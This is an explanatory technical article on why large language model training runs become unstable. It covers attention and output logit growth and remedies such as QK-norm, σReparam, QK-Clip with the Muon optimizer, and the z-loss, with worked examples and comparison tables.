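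Two curves that move together don't show which one causes the other, so the researchers took a stable run and suddenly multiplied all its attention logits by ten. When they did this at epoch 10, while the learning rate was still rising, the entropy fell to nearly zero and training became unstable. At epoch 50 the same change did less harm, and the model recovered but ended up less accurate. The largest curvature of the loss exceeded the limit for stable training after the early intervention but not after the late one.

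This is good evidence that large logits can destabilize a run, but weaker evidence about how runs usually fail, because logits normally grow over many steps rather than jumping tenfold in one.

The nearly vanishing softmax gradient in the two-key example is compatible with Zhai and colleagues' finding that entropy collapse tends to bring large gradients. When two keys are nearly tied, $p(1-p)$ is near its maximum of 0.25, and quadrupling the logits makes the attention share four times as sensitive to a small turn of the query. A head with large logits therefore barely responds to most changes but responds very strongly to a few, which would also fit the high curvature.

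The researchers then proved that the lowest entropy a head can reach falls roughly exponentially as the combined query and key weights grow, if size means the most that the matrix can stretch a vector (its spectral norm). Their fix, σReparam, works on the weights directly. It divides every weight matrix by its spectral norm and multiplies it by a single learned number:

$$\widehat W = \frac{\gamma}{\sigma(W)}\,W$$

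The network can still represent everything it could before, but the spectral norm now changes only through $\gamma$, which Adam moves in small steps. The team trained a vision transformer with eight combinations of learning rate, batch size and warm-up (the early period in which the learning rate rises). Training diverged in seven of the eight with the ordinary weights, and in none with σReparam.

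### Small models as stand-ins for large ones

Wortsman and colleagues found that much smaller models, trained at high learning rates, fail in the same way as an 8-billion-weight model. Researchers can therefore study the failure without repeatedly training a model that large, which few have the resources to do. In two models whose sizes differed a thousandfold, the largest attention logit grew and the loss diverged, and QK-norm prevented both.

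They trained each model at seven learning rates, from 0.0003 to 0.3, and summarized the results as learning-rate sensitivity. If $\ell(\eta)$ is the final loss at learning rate $\eta$, $\ell_0$ the loss before training and $\ell^*$ the best final loss at any of the rates, this is the average

$$\mathbb{E}_\eta\left[\min(\ell(\eta),\,\ell_0) - \ell^*\right]$$

Suppose the untrained loss is 10, and a model reaches its best loss of 3 at five of the seven rates but diverges at the other two. Its sensitivity is $(7+7)/7 = 2$. A perfectly stable model would score zero, but so would a model that learned nothing at any rate, so the researchers recommend looking at the full curves as well.

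Without QK-norm, larger models diverged at lower learning rates. With it, a model with 1.2 billion weights trained successfully at a rate of 0.3, a thousand times the lowest rate in the test. Sensitivity still rose with size, and it rose faster when the researchers added layers than when they made the layers wider. A longer warm-up reduced it. They also tried μParam, a set of scaling rules that keeps the best learning rate roughly constant as models get wider, but it didn't remove the need for QK-norm at high rates. (The study also covers a second instability, in the output logits.)

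The researchers tested whether large attention logits do harm on their own by rescaling the queries and keys of a network with 10 million weights so that the largest logit was close to a chosen value. The loss got worse when the largest logit was about 1,000. At 10,000, the loss was higher than that of the same network with all its attention and feedforward layers removed.

They also investigated why logits grow, and found that queries and keys became longer but didn't point in more similar directions. They hypothesize that attention logits grow too large first because these logits depend on the product of two weight matrices. If all the weights double, most activations double but attention logits quadruple. This would explain why the instability starts in attention, but not why the weights keep growing.

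The instability also appeared when the softmax was replaced with a function that handles each logit separately. Softmax saturation, which the ViT-22B team and Zhai and colleagues had both focused on, therefore can't be the whole explanation.

In the same study, the researchers used their plots to look for problems that nobody had documented well. The typical size of the gradient fell as models and learning rates grew, and in the largest runs it was about $10^{-8}$, the default value of Adam's $\varepsilon$. Weights with gradients that small barely change, as Molybog and colleagues had seen in a much larger model. Lowering $\varepsilon$ to $10^{-15}$ improved the loss of a 4.8-billion-weight model at a learning rate of 0.3, while raising it to $10^{-6}$ made the run diverge. After measuring the smaller gradients, the researchers explained that the residual stream grows at high learning rates.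 The last layer normalization divides the gradient by the stream's size, so the rest of the network receives a smaller gradient.

### Testing the fixes against one another

Rybakov, Chrzanowski and colleagues at NVIDIA used the same technique to compare remedies in *Methods of Improving LLM Training Stability* (2024). They trained a language model with 830 million weights at six learning rates between 0.006 and 0.08 and recorded which runs diverged.

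| Change to the model | Highest stable learning rate |
|---|---|
| None | 0.006 |
| Halve all attention logits | 0.008 |
| σReparam | 0.02 |
| Cap attention logits smoothly at 50 | 0.04 |
| QK-norm | 0.04 |
| QK-norm, plus normalization after two other layers | 0.04 |
| QK-norm and capping together | 0.06 |
| Normalize queries, keys and values, but not the attention part's input | 0.06 |

The plots alone would have misled Rybakov and colleagues about the main cause of the divergence. In a diverging run, the outputs of the layer that produces the queries, keys and values, and of the last layers in the attention and feedforward parts, grew to more than twice their size in a healthy run. But normalizing the outputs of those last layers as well as the queries and keys made the model no more stable than QK-norm alone, so the researchers concluded that the main cause lay in the queries and keys.

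QK-norm also improved the model at an ordinary learning rate, lowering perplexity (the exponential of the loss) from 11.19 to 10.84. Capping the logits allowed the same maximum learning rate but didn't improve perplexity, so the improvement probably comes from more than limiting the logits. It may not carry over to larger models. Tao, Qiao and colleagues (2026), in *Large Language Models without QK-Normalization*, trained language models of five sizes with and without QK-norm. QK-norm clearly lowered the loss at 190 million weights, but from 760 million to 7 billion weights the losses with and without it were within 0.01 of each other.

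### Marin adds QK-norm in the middle of a run

Marin is an open-source project that began at Stanford and publishes its training runs as they happen. In the summer of 2025 it trained a 32-billion-weight language model without QK-norm. An 8-billion-weight model and a 70-billion-weight trial run had both been stable without it, and Marin admits in its retrospective to "some hubris" about this. The developers add that Meta apparently trained much larger Llama 3 models without it.

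The loss spiked far more often than in those earlier runs, but it always recovered. The developers nevertheless tried several remedies. Gradient norms were usually about 0.2, so at step 56,400 they lowered the clipping threshold from 1.0 to 0.2. They had also noticed that unusually large weight updates came before the spikes, as in the CLIP study, so near step 72,200 they began to shrink any update more than two standard deviations above its recent average. Later they skipped such updates altogether. These measures may have made the spikes milder but didn't stop them. (The team also turned update clipping off by accident for a few thousand steps, which may have made matters worse.)

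Then the loss spiked and settled at a higher level than before. The developers went back to step 80,000 and rebuilt the optimizer's state from an earlier, healthy checkpoint, which helped for a few thousand steps. They also switched from Adam to Muon, a newer optimizer that doesn't use a second-moment estimate for most weights. With Muon, the loss went wrong slightly later, then began to climb. They hadn't had time to tune Muon, so this result is weak evidence about Muon itself, but after these failures they suspected the attention layers.

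They added QK-norm to the network from step 80,000, kept the existing weights and optimizer state, and raised the learning rate again from a low value over 1,000 steps. The loss jumped at first because the attention heads had learned to work with unnormalized queries and keys. According to Marin's note on the spikes, the loss recovered after about 6.5 billion tokens, or roughly 200 steps. The retrospective and Google Open Source Blog's *Training Marin 32B* (2025) both put the recovery at about 10 billion. Both figures are under half a percent of the 2.7 trillion tokens the model had already processed. The spikes disappeared, and the model trained for another 80,000 steps before its final phase. On release, it beat Olmo 2 32B, previously the best fully open model, on 32 of 42 tests.

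Marin's developers didn't run a control, such as a restart with the same learning-rate warm-up but without QK-norm. Still, the restarted run went without spikes for as many steps as the original run had lasted, which would be surprising if the restart alone had stopped them. It's less clear why QK-norm stopped them. Marin had fast spikes, which Wortsman and colleagues explicitly excluded from their study of slow divergence. The developers had been monitoring gradients and updates, and they chose QK-norm because other laboratories had reported that it worked. They didn't establish what had gone wrong in the attention layers.

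### What QK-norm costs

QK-norm adds little arithmetic, but it can slow training. *YuLan-Mini* (Hu, Song and colleagues, 2024) describes a 2.4-billion-weight model from Renmin University of China. In tests on a smaller version, QK-norm kept the attention logits and gradients under control but lengthened training by 34 percent. The team instead used carefully scaled starting weights and an extra learned factor for each weight matrix. The 34 percent figure comes from one team's software, and the slowdown is probably smaller in most cases, since many larger models use QK-norm.

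Query-key normalization also doesn't work in every architecture. *The Quantization Benefits of Residual-Free Transformers* (2026) tested it in a network without a residual stream, and the loss got stuck near 7.4. The same network reached a loss of about 2.67 when the researchers instead set the scale of the attention logits separately for each depth.

Another drawback is that normalization removes the information carried by the lengths of queries and keys. A longer query multiplies all of a token's logits, which makes its attention more selective, and a longer key makes a token count for more with every query that already matches it. Tao and colleagues tested whether trained models use key length. In models with 190 million weights, they swapped the lengths of keys between different texts without changing the keys' directions. The loss rose by 0.188 in the ordinary model and by only 0.00012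 in the one with QK-norm. The ordinary model clearly relied on key lengths, but networks seem able to manage without them on ordinary text, since the larger models reached nearly the same loss with or without QK-norm.

Long texts are a more serious problem. In *Cracks in the Foundation*, Bertsch, Soldaini and colleagues (2026) trained 26 models with 7 to 8 billion weights on the same data, varying only a few details of the architecture. They then gave each model the same extra training on texts of 64,000 tokens and scored it on HELMET, a set of long-text tasks, at a length of 32,000 tokens. The scores ranged from 29.9 to 56.4.

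Normalization had a larger effect than any other single choice. Removing QK-norm from the Olmo 3 design and moving layer normalization to the start of each part raised the score by 6 points, and making the opposite changes to the Llama 3 design lowered it by 3.8 points. Each comparison changes two things, but Bertsch and colleagues report that QK-norm matters more than where the other normalization goes. The worst model combined QK-norm with two other common choices that save memory, and it did far worse than expected from their separate effects.

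Developers could easily miss this damage, because the training loss before the long-text phase explained only 29 percent of the variation in the final scores. More training on long texts didn't remove the differences. After 50 billion tokens, the worst design still scored below what the Llama 3 design had reached after 1 billion.

Part of the reason may be simple arithmetic. If a head is to give a share $p$ of its attention to one token out of $n$, and the other logits are all equal, the gap has to be

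$$\log\frac{p\,(n-1)}{1-p}$$

For one token to get a 0.9 share of a head's attention among 4,096 tokens, its logit must be 10.5 higher than the others. In a text of 65,536 tokens, the same gap gives a share of 0.36, and a share of 0.9 requires a gap of 13.3. An ordinary head can widen the gap by making some query vectors longer. A head with QK-norm needs a closer match in direction between query and key, or a higher gain, which applies to all tokens. *SharpDraft* (2026), a paper on faster text generation, cites earlier work showing that attention spreads out in this way on long texts when the logits have a fixed limit.

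The limit is probably not too tight. In a head with 128 dimensions and gains of 1, the gap can reach 22.6, well above 13.3, and *Shortcut Before Circuit* also rules out too small a range as the reason its models failed to learn retrieval. Measurements of how QK-norm affects attention are inconclusive. Bertsch and colleagues report that it lowers entropy, but an earlier study they cite found that it spreads attention more widely. They did find that models with QK-norm gave less attention to a relevant passage hidden in a long text.

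### Which models use it

Most of the well-known open model families from 2025 and 2026 that these studies describe use some form of QK-norm. The entries for MiniMax M2, Qwen3-Next and Tiny Aya come from AI researcher Sebastian Raschka's guide to QK-norm.

| Model | QK-norm |
|---|---|
| Olmo 2 and Olmo 3 | Yes, across all of a layer's heads together |
| Qwen 3, Gemma 3 and Marin 32B | Yes, in each head separately |
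| MiniMax M2 | Yes, in a per-head variant |
| Qwen3-Next | Yes, in a variant with zero-centered gains |
| DeepSeek-V4 | Yes, on queries and on compressed entries that serve as both keys and values |
| Llama 3 | No |
| Tiny Aya | No, its developers removed it |

*DeepSeek-V4* (2026) explains that query-key normalization (QK-norm) was originally meant to keep attention logits from exploding. A developer of Cohere's Tiny Aya told Raschka that the company dropped QK-norm because it could interact badly with long texts.

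Removing QK-norm isn't always safe. Bertsch and colleagues also tried removing it while keeping the Olmo arrangement, which puts layer normalization at the end of each part, and every such run diverged before 140 billion tokens. A developer who wants both stability and good long-text performance may need to change several parts of the design together or control the logits another way. The Kimi K2 team controlled them with QK-Clip, which shrinks a head's query and key weights whenever the head's largest logit gets too high.

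## Clipping query and key weights in Kimi K2

In 2025 the Chinese company Moonshot AI trained Kimi K2, a mixture-of-experts model with 1.04 trillion weights, about 32 billion of which are active for each token. It is unrelated to LLM360's K2 models. The technical report, *Kimi K2* (2025), introduces QK-Clip, which controls attention logits by editing the weights. Moonshot needed QK-Clip because it had replaced the Adam optimizer with Muon, and attention logits exploded more often as a result.

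### The Muon optimizer

Adam treats a weight matrix as a collection of separate numbers and gives each its own step size. Muon works on the whole matrix at once. It keeps a running sum of recent gradients,

$$B_t = \mu B_{t-1} + G_t$$

and factors it as $B_t = U S V^\top$. The diagonal matrix $S$ holds the singular values, which are the factors by which $B_t$ stretches vectors along a set of perpendicular directions. Muon discards $S$ and updates the weights with what remains:

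$$W_{t+1} = W_t - \eta\, U V^\top$$

If the singular values are 10, 1 and 0.1, they all become 1, so the direction with the weakest gradient gets as large an update as the one with the strongest. Factoring the matrix exactly at every step would be slow, but in practice about five rounds of matrix multiplication give a good enough approximation.

Moonshot wanted to use Muon because high-quality text is scarce, and in the company's earlier experiments Muon had learned substantially more than Adam from the same data and computing time. Wang, Zhang and colleagues (2025) argue in *Muon Outperforms Adam in Tail-End Associative Memory Learning* that Muon learns rare facts better than Adam. Common facts dominate an ordinary gradient, and Muon gives rare ones a larger share of each update by making the update's singular values equal.

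Wang and colleagues also tested which weights benefit from Muon. In a model with 160 million weights, the loss after 10,000 steps was 3.924 with Adam throughout and 3.565 with Muon on all the attention and feedforward matrices. Using Adam for just the query and key matrices raised the loss only to 3.586. Muon therefore helped least in the matrices that caused trouble for Moonshot. A developer could perhaps train those with Adam, but the logits in this small model were stable anyway, so the experiment doesn't show whether that would keep logits from exploding.

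### Logits above 1,000

Moonshot first used plain Muon to train a mid-sized model with 53 billion weights, 9 billion of them active per token. Its largest attention logits quickly passed 1,000. The team writes that logits of this size usually bring loss spikes and sometimes divergence, though it doesn't report that this run diverged. Wortsman and colleagues had seen the loss of a much smaller network begin to worsen when its logits reached about the same size.

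The team considered and rejected the existing remedies, including stronger weight decay, which pulls every weight slightly towards zero at each step. Jianlin Su, a member of the Kimi team, writes in a blog post on QK-Clip (translated by main-horse) that enough decay to control the logits would significantly harm the model.

Another was soft-capping, which Google used in its Gemma 2 models. It passes each logit $x$ through a function that levels off at a chosen cap $\tau$:

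$$\mathrm{softcap}(x) = \tau \tanh(x/\tau)$$

With a cap of 100, soft-capping turns a logit of 400 into 99.93 and a logit of 800 into 99.99998. This keeps the softmax's inputs below 100, but the dot product before the cap can keep growing. Su tested this and found that the raw logits did remain unbounded. In *English (unofficial) translations of posts at kexue.fm*, he concludes that soft-capping only turns one problem into another. That may be too harsh in general, since Rybakov and colleagues found that capping at 50 allowed the same maximum learning rate as QK-norm.

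QK-norm had a different problem. Kimi K2 uses multi-head latent attention (MLA), a design from DeepSeek that saves memory when the model generates text. For each earlier token, the model stores a short compressed vector $c_j$ in place of full keys and values. The content part of a head's key would be $W c_j$, but the model never has to compute it, because

$$q_i \cdot (W c_j) = (W^\top q_i)\cdot c_j$$

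The model can apply the matrix to the query once and compare the result directly with every stored vector. QK-norm divides each key by its own length, so the model would have to build each key to find its length, which the compression is meant to avoid.

### One head, step by step

QK-Clip avoids this difficulty because it changes only the weights, and only during training, so the finished model runs the same way it would have without clipping.

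While the model processes a batch of text, the program records the largest logit in each head $h$. This is $S^h_{\max}$, the maximum over all pairs of tokens in all the texts in the batch. The optimizer then updates the weights as usual. Afterwards the program compares each recorded maximum with a threshold $\tau$, which Moonshot set at 100, and computes

$$\gamma_h = \min\left(1,\ \frac{\tau}{S^h_{\max}}\right)$$

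If the maximum is 100 or less, $\gamma_h$ is 1 and the head doesn't change. Otherwise, the program multiplies the head's query and key weights by $\sqrt{\gamma_h}$.

If a head's largest logit is 400, then $\gamma_h$ is 0.25 and its square root is 0.5, so clipping halves both the query weights and the key weights. Every logit in the head shrinks to a quarter of its value, the largest from 400 to 100. Each query still ranks the tokens in the same order but spreads its attention more evenly across them.

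Most corrections are probably much smaller than this, because the check runs after every step and should catch a head's growing logits early. If the maximum logit is 102, the correction shrinks the weights by about 1 percent. A logit in the next batch can still exceed 100, because the correction is based on the previous batch's maximum.

In MLA, each query and key has a content part and a part that encodes the token's position, and all the heads in a layer share the same position key. Shrinking that key would also affect heads that don't need clipping, so QK-Clip leaves it unchanged and multiplies the clipped head's position query by the full $\gamma_h$. In the example, QK-Clip halves the content query and content key and reduces the position query to a quarter, so both parts of the dot product fall to a quarter of their original size.

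The simplest version of Moonshot's clipping computed one factor from the largest logit in any head and applied it to every head. The team chose a separate factor for each head after observing that logits exploded in only a small subset of heads. They made this choice by looking at the largest logit in each head, without needing a theory of what those heads do.

### The full training run

Kimi K2 was trained on 15.5 trillion tokens. The largest logits rose quickly to 100, stayed there under QK-Clip, and settled into a lower range after about 30 percent of training. During the first 70,000 steps, 12.7 percent of the heads, or about 500 of 3,904 (61 layers of 64 heads each), triggered the clip at least once. After that, every head's maximum stayed below 100, so QK-Clip no longer changed any weights.

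Kimi K2's published loss curve, which is unsmoothed and omits only the very beginning of training, has no visible spikes. This is rare for a run on this scale. For example, LLM360's model with 375 billion weights had 154 spikes on its final path, although the two runs differed in too many ways for the comparison to isolate the effect of QK-Clip.

Moonshot didn't report a trillion-weight run without clipping, which would have been extremely expensive, so some of the stability may have come from elsewhere. For example, Muon keeps no second-moment estimate, so the matrices it trains can't have the spikes that an outdated estimate causes. We also can't tell whether the logits in the 500 heads would have come down without clipping. But the logits grew too large under plain Muon in the 53-billion-weight trial, and it would have been reckless to train a model twenty times larger in the hope that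 they would come down by themselves.

The team ran a controlled test of whether clipping does harm. It trained two models with 3 billion weights each, one with plain Muon and one with QK-Clip, and set the threshold at only 30 to make the clipping more aggressive. The two loss curves were almost the same, and the clipped model was not significantly worse on other tasks. This is reassuring about side effects, at least in small models, but provides little evidence about the benefit of clipping.

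### Why logits grow under Muon

The same technical report offers an explanation, which the team calls a hypothesis. If $x_i$ and $x_j$ are the vectors that enter the attention part, then before the division by $\sqrt{d_h}$ the dot product obeys

$$|q_i \cdot k_j| \le \lVert x_i\rVert\, \lVert x_j\rVert\, \lVert W_q\rVert\, \lVert W_k\rVert$$

where the size of a weight matrix means its spectral norm, or largest singular value. Normalization limits the size of the inputs, so unlimited growth has to come from the weights.

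An Adam update typically has a few large singular values and many small ones, while all of a Muon update's singular values are equal. The team suspects that an update spread over so many directions is more likely to line up with directions in which the weight matrix already stretches vectors, and to stretch them further. Its evidence is that Muon left the singular values of an earlier 16-billion-weight model more evenly spread than Adam did. This supports the claim that Muon's updates are spread over more directions, but it doesn't show that the updates line up with the weights.

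Liu, Wang and Luo (2026), in *Musec*, tracked the growth directly in a 613-million-weight model trained with Muon at a high learning rate. Spectral norms reached 300 to 400 in the query, key, value, output and feedforward matrices. QK-Clip limited some of the growth in the query and key matrices but left the others large. They conclude that QK-Clip treats a symptom, and that the cause is that Muon makes all singular values equal.

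Their alternative reduces large singular values and leaves small ones nearly unchanged. For a threshold $D$, it replaces each singular value $w$ with

$$\frac{D w}{\sqrt{w^2 + D^2}}$$

With $D = 1$, the values 10, 1 and 0.1 become about 0.995, 0.71 and 0.0995. Spectral norms stayed below 10 in all the measured matrices. At the highest learning rates, plain Muon failed at all three model sizes tested. With QK-Clip added, the two smaller models still failed, and the largest trained but ended with a much worse loss. The new method remained stable at all three sizes.

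These results make the Kimi team's account of weight growth more convincing and show that QK-Clip can't stabilize every training run. They are weaker evidence that QK-Clip is inadequate in practice, because the new method only matched the existing ones when learning rates were well chosen, and the largest model in the study was about 600 times smaller than Kimi K2.

### Large logits in a healthy model

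A large maximum logit doesn't always indicate a problem. In *Muon-RT*, Das, Verma and Mishra (2026) measured every head in Alibaba's Qwen2.5-7B-Instruct on 24 prompts. The largest logit was about 4,800, and 26 to 28 heads had logits above 100, yet the model works normally. They attribute the high values to heads that send most of their attention to one uninformative token, driven by constants that this model adds to its queries and keys.

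They then fine-tuned the model on new tasks. The overall maximum logit stayed within 1 percent of its starting value under Adam, Muon and their own variant, Muon-RT. Clipping at Moonshot's threshold would have immediately cut the logits of the most extreme head by 98 percent, even though the maximum was not growing.

Das and colleagues therefore gave each head its own threshold, 10 percent above the largest logit it produced in the first ten steps. This gentler clipping still had mixed effects. On a tool-use task, it raised accuracy from 69.1 to 73.2 percent with a version of Muon without momentum, which is hard to explain because the logits weren't growing. With Muon-RT, accuracy fell from 74.2 to 66.0 percent. Muon-RT bases part of each update on the difference between the model and a slowly changing copy of it. Clipping only one of them creates a difference unrelated to learning, and the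 optimizer then keeps shrinking the clipped head for more than 200 steps.

The level at which logits destabilize training evidently depends on the model. Wortsman and colleagues could use a maximum logit of 10,000 to predict divergence because they were comparing closely related models at the same point in training. For an unfamiliar model, a maximum that keeps rising is probably a better warning than a high one. Moonshot's threshold of 100 worked as a limit for a model trained under it, but it would be a poor test of whether a finished model has problems.

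### Later models and optimizers

QK-Clip is now a standard option in NVIDIA's training software. *Scalable Training of Mixture-of-Experts Models with Megatron Core* (2026) describes hardware-accelerated support for it, and NVIDIA's documentation page *core.optimizer.qk_clip* recommends it for Muon. The function has a setting that records the largest logit without changing any weights, so a team can monitor it before deciding whether to clip the weights.

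*Motif 3* (2026) adapts the method to grouped-query attention, in which several query heads share one set of keys. If each of those heads could shrink the shared keys whenever its own logits got too large, repeated clipping might collapse the keys. The method therefore divides the correction unevenly between queries and keys, but still scales the clipped head's logits by exactly $\gamma_h$.

Other Muon users control the logits differently. DeepSeek-V4 also trained with Muon, but its attention design allowed it to use a form of QK-norm.

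Moonshot has changed both the optimizer and the attention layers. Its July 2026 announcement of Kimi K3, a model with 2.8 trillion weights, describes Per-Head Muon, which optimizes each attention head independently (Kimi, 2026). Ordinary Muon equalizes the singular values of a matrix that holds many heads. Optimizing each head separately may not be best, however. *When and Why Grouping Attention Heads Accelerates Muon Optimization* (2026) reports that an intermediate grouping of query and key heads, chosen at random, did best among the settings tested.

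Most of Kimi K3's attention layers no longer compute a softmax over all earlier tokens. *Kimi K3 Architecture Notes* (Raschka, 2026) reports that 69 of its 93 layers use Kimi Delta Attention, which carries information forward in a running memory of fixed size. The other 24 use MLA with an added learned gate that controls how much of the attention output passes through. In Kimi K3.1 Pro, released in November 2026, Moonshot replaced those 24 with layers that attend to at most 2,048 selected tokens per query. Moonshot credits Per-Head Muon and the gates, among other changes, with keeping training stable at this size, and the announcement doesn't mention QK-Clip.

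## Drifting output logits and the z-loss

QK-norm and QK-Clip limit the attention logits, but the output logits can still grow. These are the scores that the last layer gives to every token in the vocabulary. In some runs they all drift in the same direction for thousands of steps, and eventually the loss rises and never comes back down. The usual remedy is the z-loss, a small penalty added to the training loss, which Google used to train PaLM in 2022. Researchers did not show experimentally how the drift harms training until October 2026.

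### The penalty and its gradient

The softmax that turns output logits into probabilities divides by the sum

$$Z = \sum_{j} e^{z_j}$$

and the z-loss is the squared logarithm of this sum, multiplied by a small coefficient:

$$\mathcal{L}_z = \lambda\,(\log Z)^2, \qquad \lambda = 10^{-4}$$

The penalty is zero when $Z = 1$. Each logit then equals the logarithm of its token's probability, so a model that gave 50,304 tokens equal probability would have logits of about −10.8. If $\log Z$ is 10, the penalty adds 0.01 to the loss. If $\log Z$ is 100, it adds 1, which is large compared with a normal loss of 2 or 3.

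Adding a constant $a$ to every logit raises $\log Z$ by $a$ but leaves the cross-entropy loss unchanged, so nothing in ordinary training holds the logits at a particular level. The z-loss does, and it needs no new measurement because the program already computes $\log Z$ for the cross-entropy loss, which is $\log Z - z_t$ for a correct token $t$.

The chain rule gives the gradient of the penalty for each logit:

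$$\frac{\partial \mathcal{L}_z}{\partial z_i} = 2\lambda \log Z \cdot \frac{1}{Z}\,\frac{\partial Z}{\partial z_i} = 2\lambda \log Z \cdot \frac{e^{z_i}}{Z} = 2\lambda \log Z \; p_i$$

where $p_i$ is the probability of token $i$. The gradient of the cross-entropy loss is $p_i - y_i$, where $y_i$ is 1 for the correct token and 0 for all others. Together they make

$$(1 + 2\lambda \log Z)\,p_i - y_i$$

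With $\log Z = 100$, the factor in front of $p_i$ is only 1.02, so the z-loss barely changes what the model learns from any one prediction. But the cross-entropy gradients sum to zero over the vocabulary, while the z-loss gradients sum to $2\lambda \log Z$, which is 0.02 here. Over many steps, the z-loss therefore pushes the logits back down, or up if $\log Z$ is negative.

### Routers, PaLM and later models

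*Z-Loss Backward Geometry in Dense Output Heads and Sparse Routers* traces the penalty on output logits back to Mesh TensorFlow, a 2018 software library, although later papers usually credit PaLM (2022). PaLM's developers reported that training was more stable when $\log Z$ stayed near zero. The ST-MoE models (2022) applied the same penalty to the router, where $Z$ is a sum over experts instead of vocabulary tokens. This kept the router's logits small, which reduced rounding errors and prevented divergence.

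Router penalties are hard to compare across models because the same $\lambda$ can have very different effects. If a router sends each token to $k$ experts, one way of averaging the penalty makes it $k$ times weaker than a plain average over tokens and layers, and one way of summing it makes it $k$ times stronger. With eight experts per token, these two versions differ by a factor of 64.

*Output Embedding Centering for Stable LLM Pretraining* (Stollenwerk, Lokrantz and Hertzberg, 2026) lists Olmo 2, Olmo 3 and Chameleon among the models that use the z-loss on output logits. Baichuan 2 uses a variant that penalizes the square of the largest logit. Google's Gemma 2 instead soft-caps its output logits, with a default cap of 30, and also soft-caps its attention logits. Soft-capping guarantees a limit, which the z-loss doesn't, but it becomes a permanent part of the model, while developers can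 drop the z-loss once training ends.

### How one rounding error changes a prediction

Early users of the z-loss already suspected that rounding errors were a problem. According to a comment in the source code of T5X (2023), Google's library for training language models, the penalty is meant to make the logits behave like log-probabilities and to keep them from drifting far from zero, "which can cause unacceptable roundoff errors in bfloat16" (another name for bf16).

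Stollenwerk and colleagues repeat an example from the ST-MoE team. Suppose there are eleven tokens, and the first has a logit of 128.5 while the other ten have logits of 128. The first token's probability is

$$p_1 = \frac{1}{1 + 10\,e^{-0.5}} \approx 0.142$$

Between 128 and 256, bf16 can represent only whole numbers, so it stores 128.5 as 128. This makes all eleven logits equal, and the first token's probability becomes $1/11$, or 0.091. If the first token is the correct one, the loss on this prediction rises from 1.96 to 2.40. Logits of 0.5 and 0 would give the same probabilities as 128.5 and 128 did before rounding, and bf16 stores 0.5 and 0 exactly.

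Programs usually subtract the largest logit before computing the softmax to keep the exponentials from overflowing. Chen and colleagues point out that this doesn't help here, because the difference between the logits has already disappeared by then.

### Does the z-loss suffice?

Wortsman and colleagues reproduced the drift in small models by training them at high learning rates, as they had done for attention logits. In a model with 2.4 million weights and a learning rate of 0.1, the output logits became very negative and the loss diverged. This happened towards the end of training, much later than the instability caused by attention logits. Without weight decay, the drift appeared in models of every size they tested. They report that the z-loss resolved it and that weight decay also helped in the larger models.

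Stollenwerk and colleagues, at the research institute AI Sweden, were less satisfied with the z-loss. They largely copied Wortsman and colleagues' experiment, with the same seven learning rates, but compared more remedies, including two new ones that change the output embeddings. Each vocabulary token has an output embedding $e_i$, which is its row in the last weight matrix, and the token's logit is the dot product of $e_i$ with the final vector $h$. The mean logit is therefore $\mu \cdot h$, where $\mu$ is the mean embedding. Embedding centering subtracts $\mu$ from every embedding after each training step, which makes the mean logit exactly zero. A softer version, the μ-loss, keeps $\mu$ small by adding $\lambda\,\mu\cdot\mu$ to the training loss.

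The researchers trained 420 models on 13.1 billion tokens each. The table gives the learning-rate sensitivity (lower is more stable) of the models with separate input and output embeddings.

| Weights | No remedy | Weight decay | Z-loss | Soft-capping | μ-loss | Centering |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 16 million | 0.306 | 0.211 | 0.054 | 0.032 | 0.031 | 0.028 |
| 29 million | 0.391 | 0.381 | 0.033 | 0.024 | 0.027 | 0.029 |
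| 57 million | 0.508 | 0.102 | 0.235 | 0.035 | 0.031 | 0.041 |
| 109 million | 0.344 | 0.231 | 0.118 | 0.050 | 0.046 | 0.051 |
| 221 million | 0.412 | 0.253 | 0.109 | 0.073 | 0.056 | 0.061 |

The z-loss made training much more stable than no remedy, but some runs with it still diverged at high learning rates. Soft-capping, the μ-loss and centering all did better at every size. The ranking was the same for models that use one embedding table for both input and output.

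This seems to contradict Wortsman and colleagues, who used the same coefficient of $10^{-4}$. Stollenwerk and colleagues argue that it doesn't, because the earlier study's plots, examined closely, show similar behavior under the z-loss. If so, the two teams mostly disagree about how much an occasional failure at an extreme learning rate matters. Chance also affects the results, because each number in the table comes from one run per learning rate, and a single divergence can change it a lot. This is probably why the z-loss did worse than weight decay at 57 million weights and better at every other size.

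The z-loss treats high and low logits differently. Its gradient is proportional to $p_i$, so it barely affects tokens with tiny probabilities, and a single logit can fall towards minus infinity without any penalty. The z-loss also depends heavily on its coefficient. Of the four values Stollenwerk and colleagues tried, the best was 0.1, a thousand times the usual setting. At 100, sensitivity rose above 1 at every model size. The μ-loss worked about equally well at every value from $10^{-4}$ up. Even with its best coefficient, the z-loss had a sensitivity of 0.101 in the largest model, against 0.056 for the μ-loss. These models are tiny by current standards, so the results don't justify simply switching to 0.1 in large ones, but the usual $10^{-4}$ doesn't seem to have been carefully optimized either.

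### Why Adam makes the logits drift together

Stollenwerk and colleagues could target the mean embedding because earlier work had found that it moves away from zero. They recount that a 2021 study found token embeddings spread almost evenly around a common center that was far from zero. In 2025, Felix and Tobias Stollenwerk traced this shift to Adam's second-moment estimate.

The gradient for the output embedding of token $i$ is $(p_i - y_i)\,h$. The probabilities $p_i$ and the targets $y_i$ each sum to 1, so these gradients cancel when summed over the vocabulary. Plain gradient descent therefore leaves the mean embedding unchanged. Adam changes it because it divides each gradient by a different number, so the updates no longer cancel.

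Suppose a vocabulary has three tokens whose embeddings are single numbers, and $h = 1$. If the correct token has probability 0.5 and the others have 0.3 and 0.2, the gradients are −0.5, 0.3 and 0.2. Plain gradient descent changes the embeddings by $0.5\eta$, $-0.3\eta$ and $-0.2\eta$, which add up to zero. If the gradients have been steady, Adam changes the embeddings by about $\eta$, $-\eta$ and $-\eta$, so the mean embedding and the mean logit both fall by about $\eta/3$ per step.

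Real gradients aren't this steady, but common and rare words have very different second-moment estimates, so the updates still don't cancel. A higher learning rate makes each leftover movement larger, and a longer run accumulates more of them.

The shift can become large in trained models. *Z-Loss Backward Geometry* measured the mean output logit of several released models on Wikipedia text. For 1 percent of tokens, it was more than 263 from zero in GPT-2 and more than 756 from zero in Pythia-160M, a small research model. The same figure was only 2.7 in the larger Pythia-1B, so larger models don't necessarily have larger shifts. Centering the embeddings left GPT-2's perplexity unchanged at 42.58.

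That result is what the mathematics predicts. Subtracting $\mu$ from every embedding lowers all the logits by the same amount, $\mu \cdot h$, so the probabilities don't change. The gradients for the embeddings depend only on the probabilities and $h$, so they don't change either. The gradient that passes back to the rest of the network is

$$\sum_i (p_i - y_i)\,(e_i - \mu) = \sum_i (p_i - y_i)\,e_i \;-\; \mu \sum_i (p_i - y_i)$$

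and the last sum is zero. Without weight decay, then, a model with drifting embeddings and a model with centered ones should make the same predictions and learn in exactly the same way.

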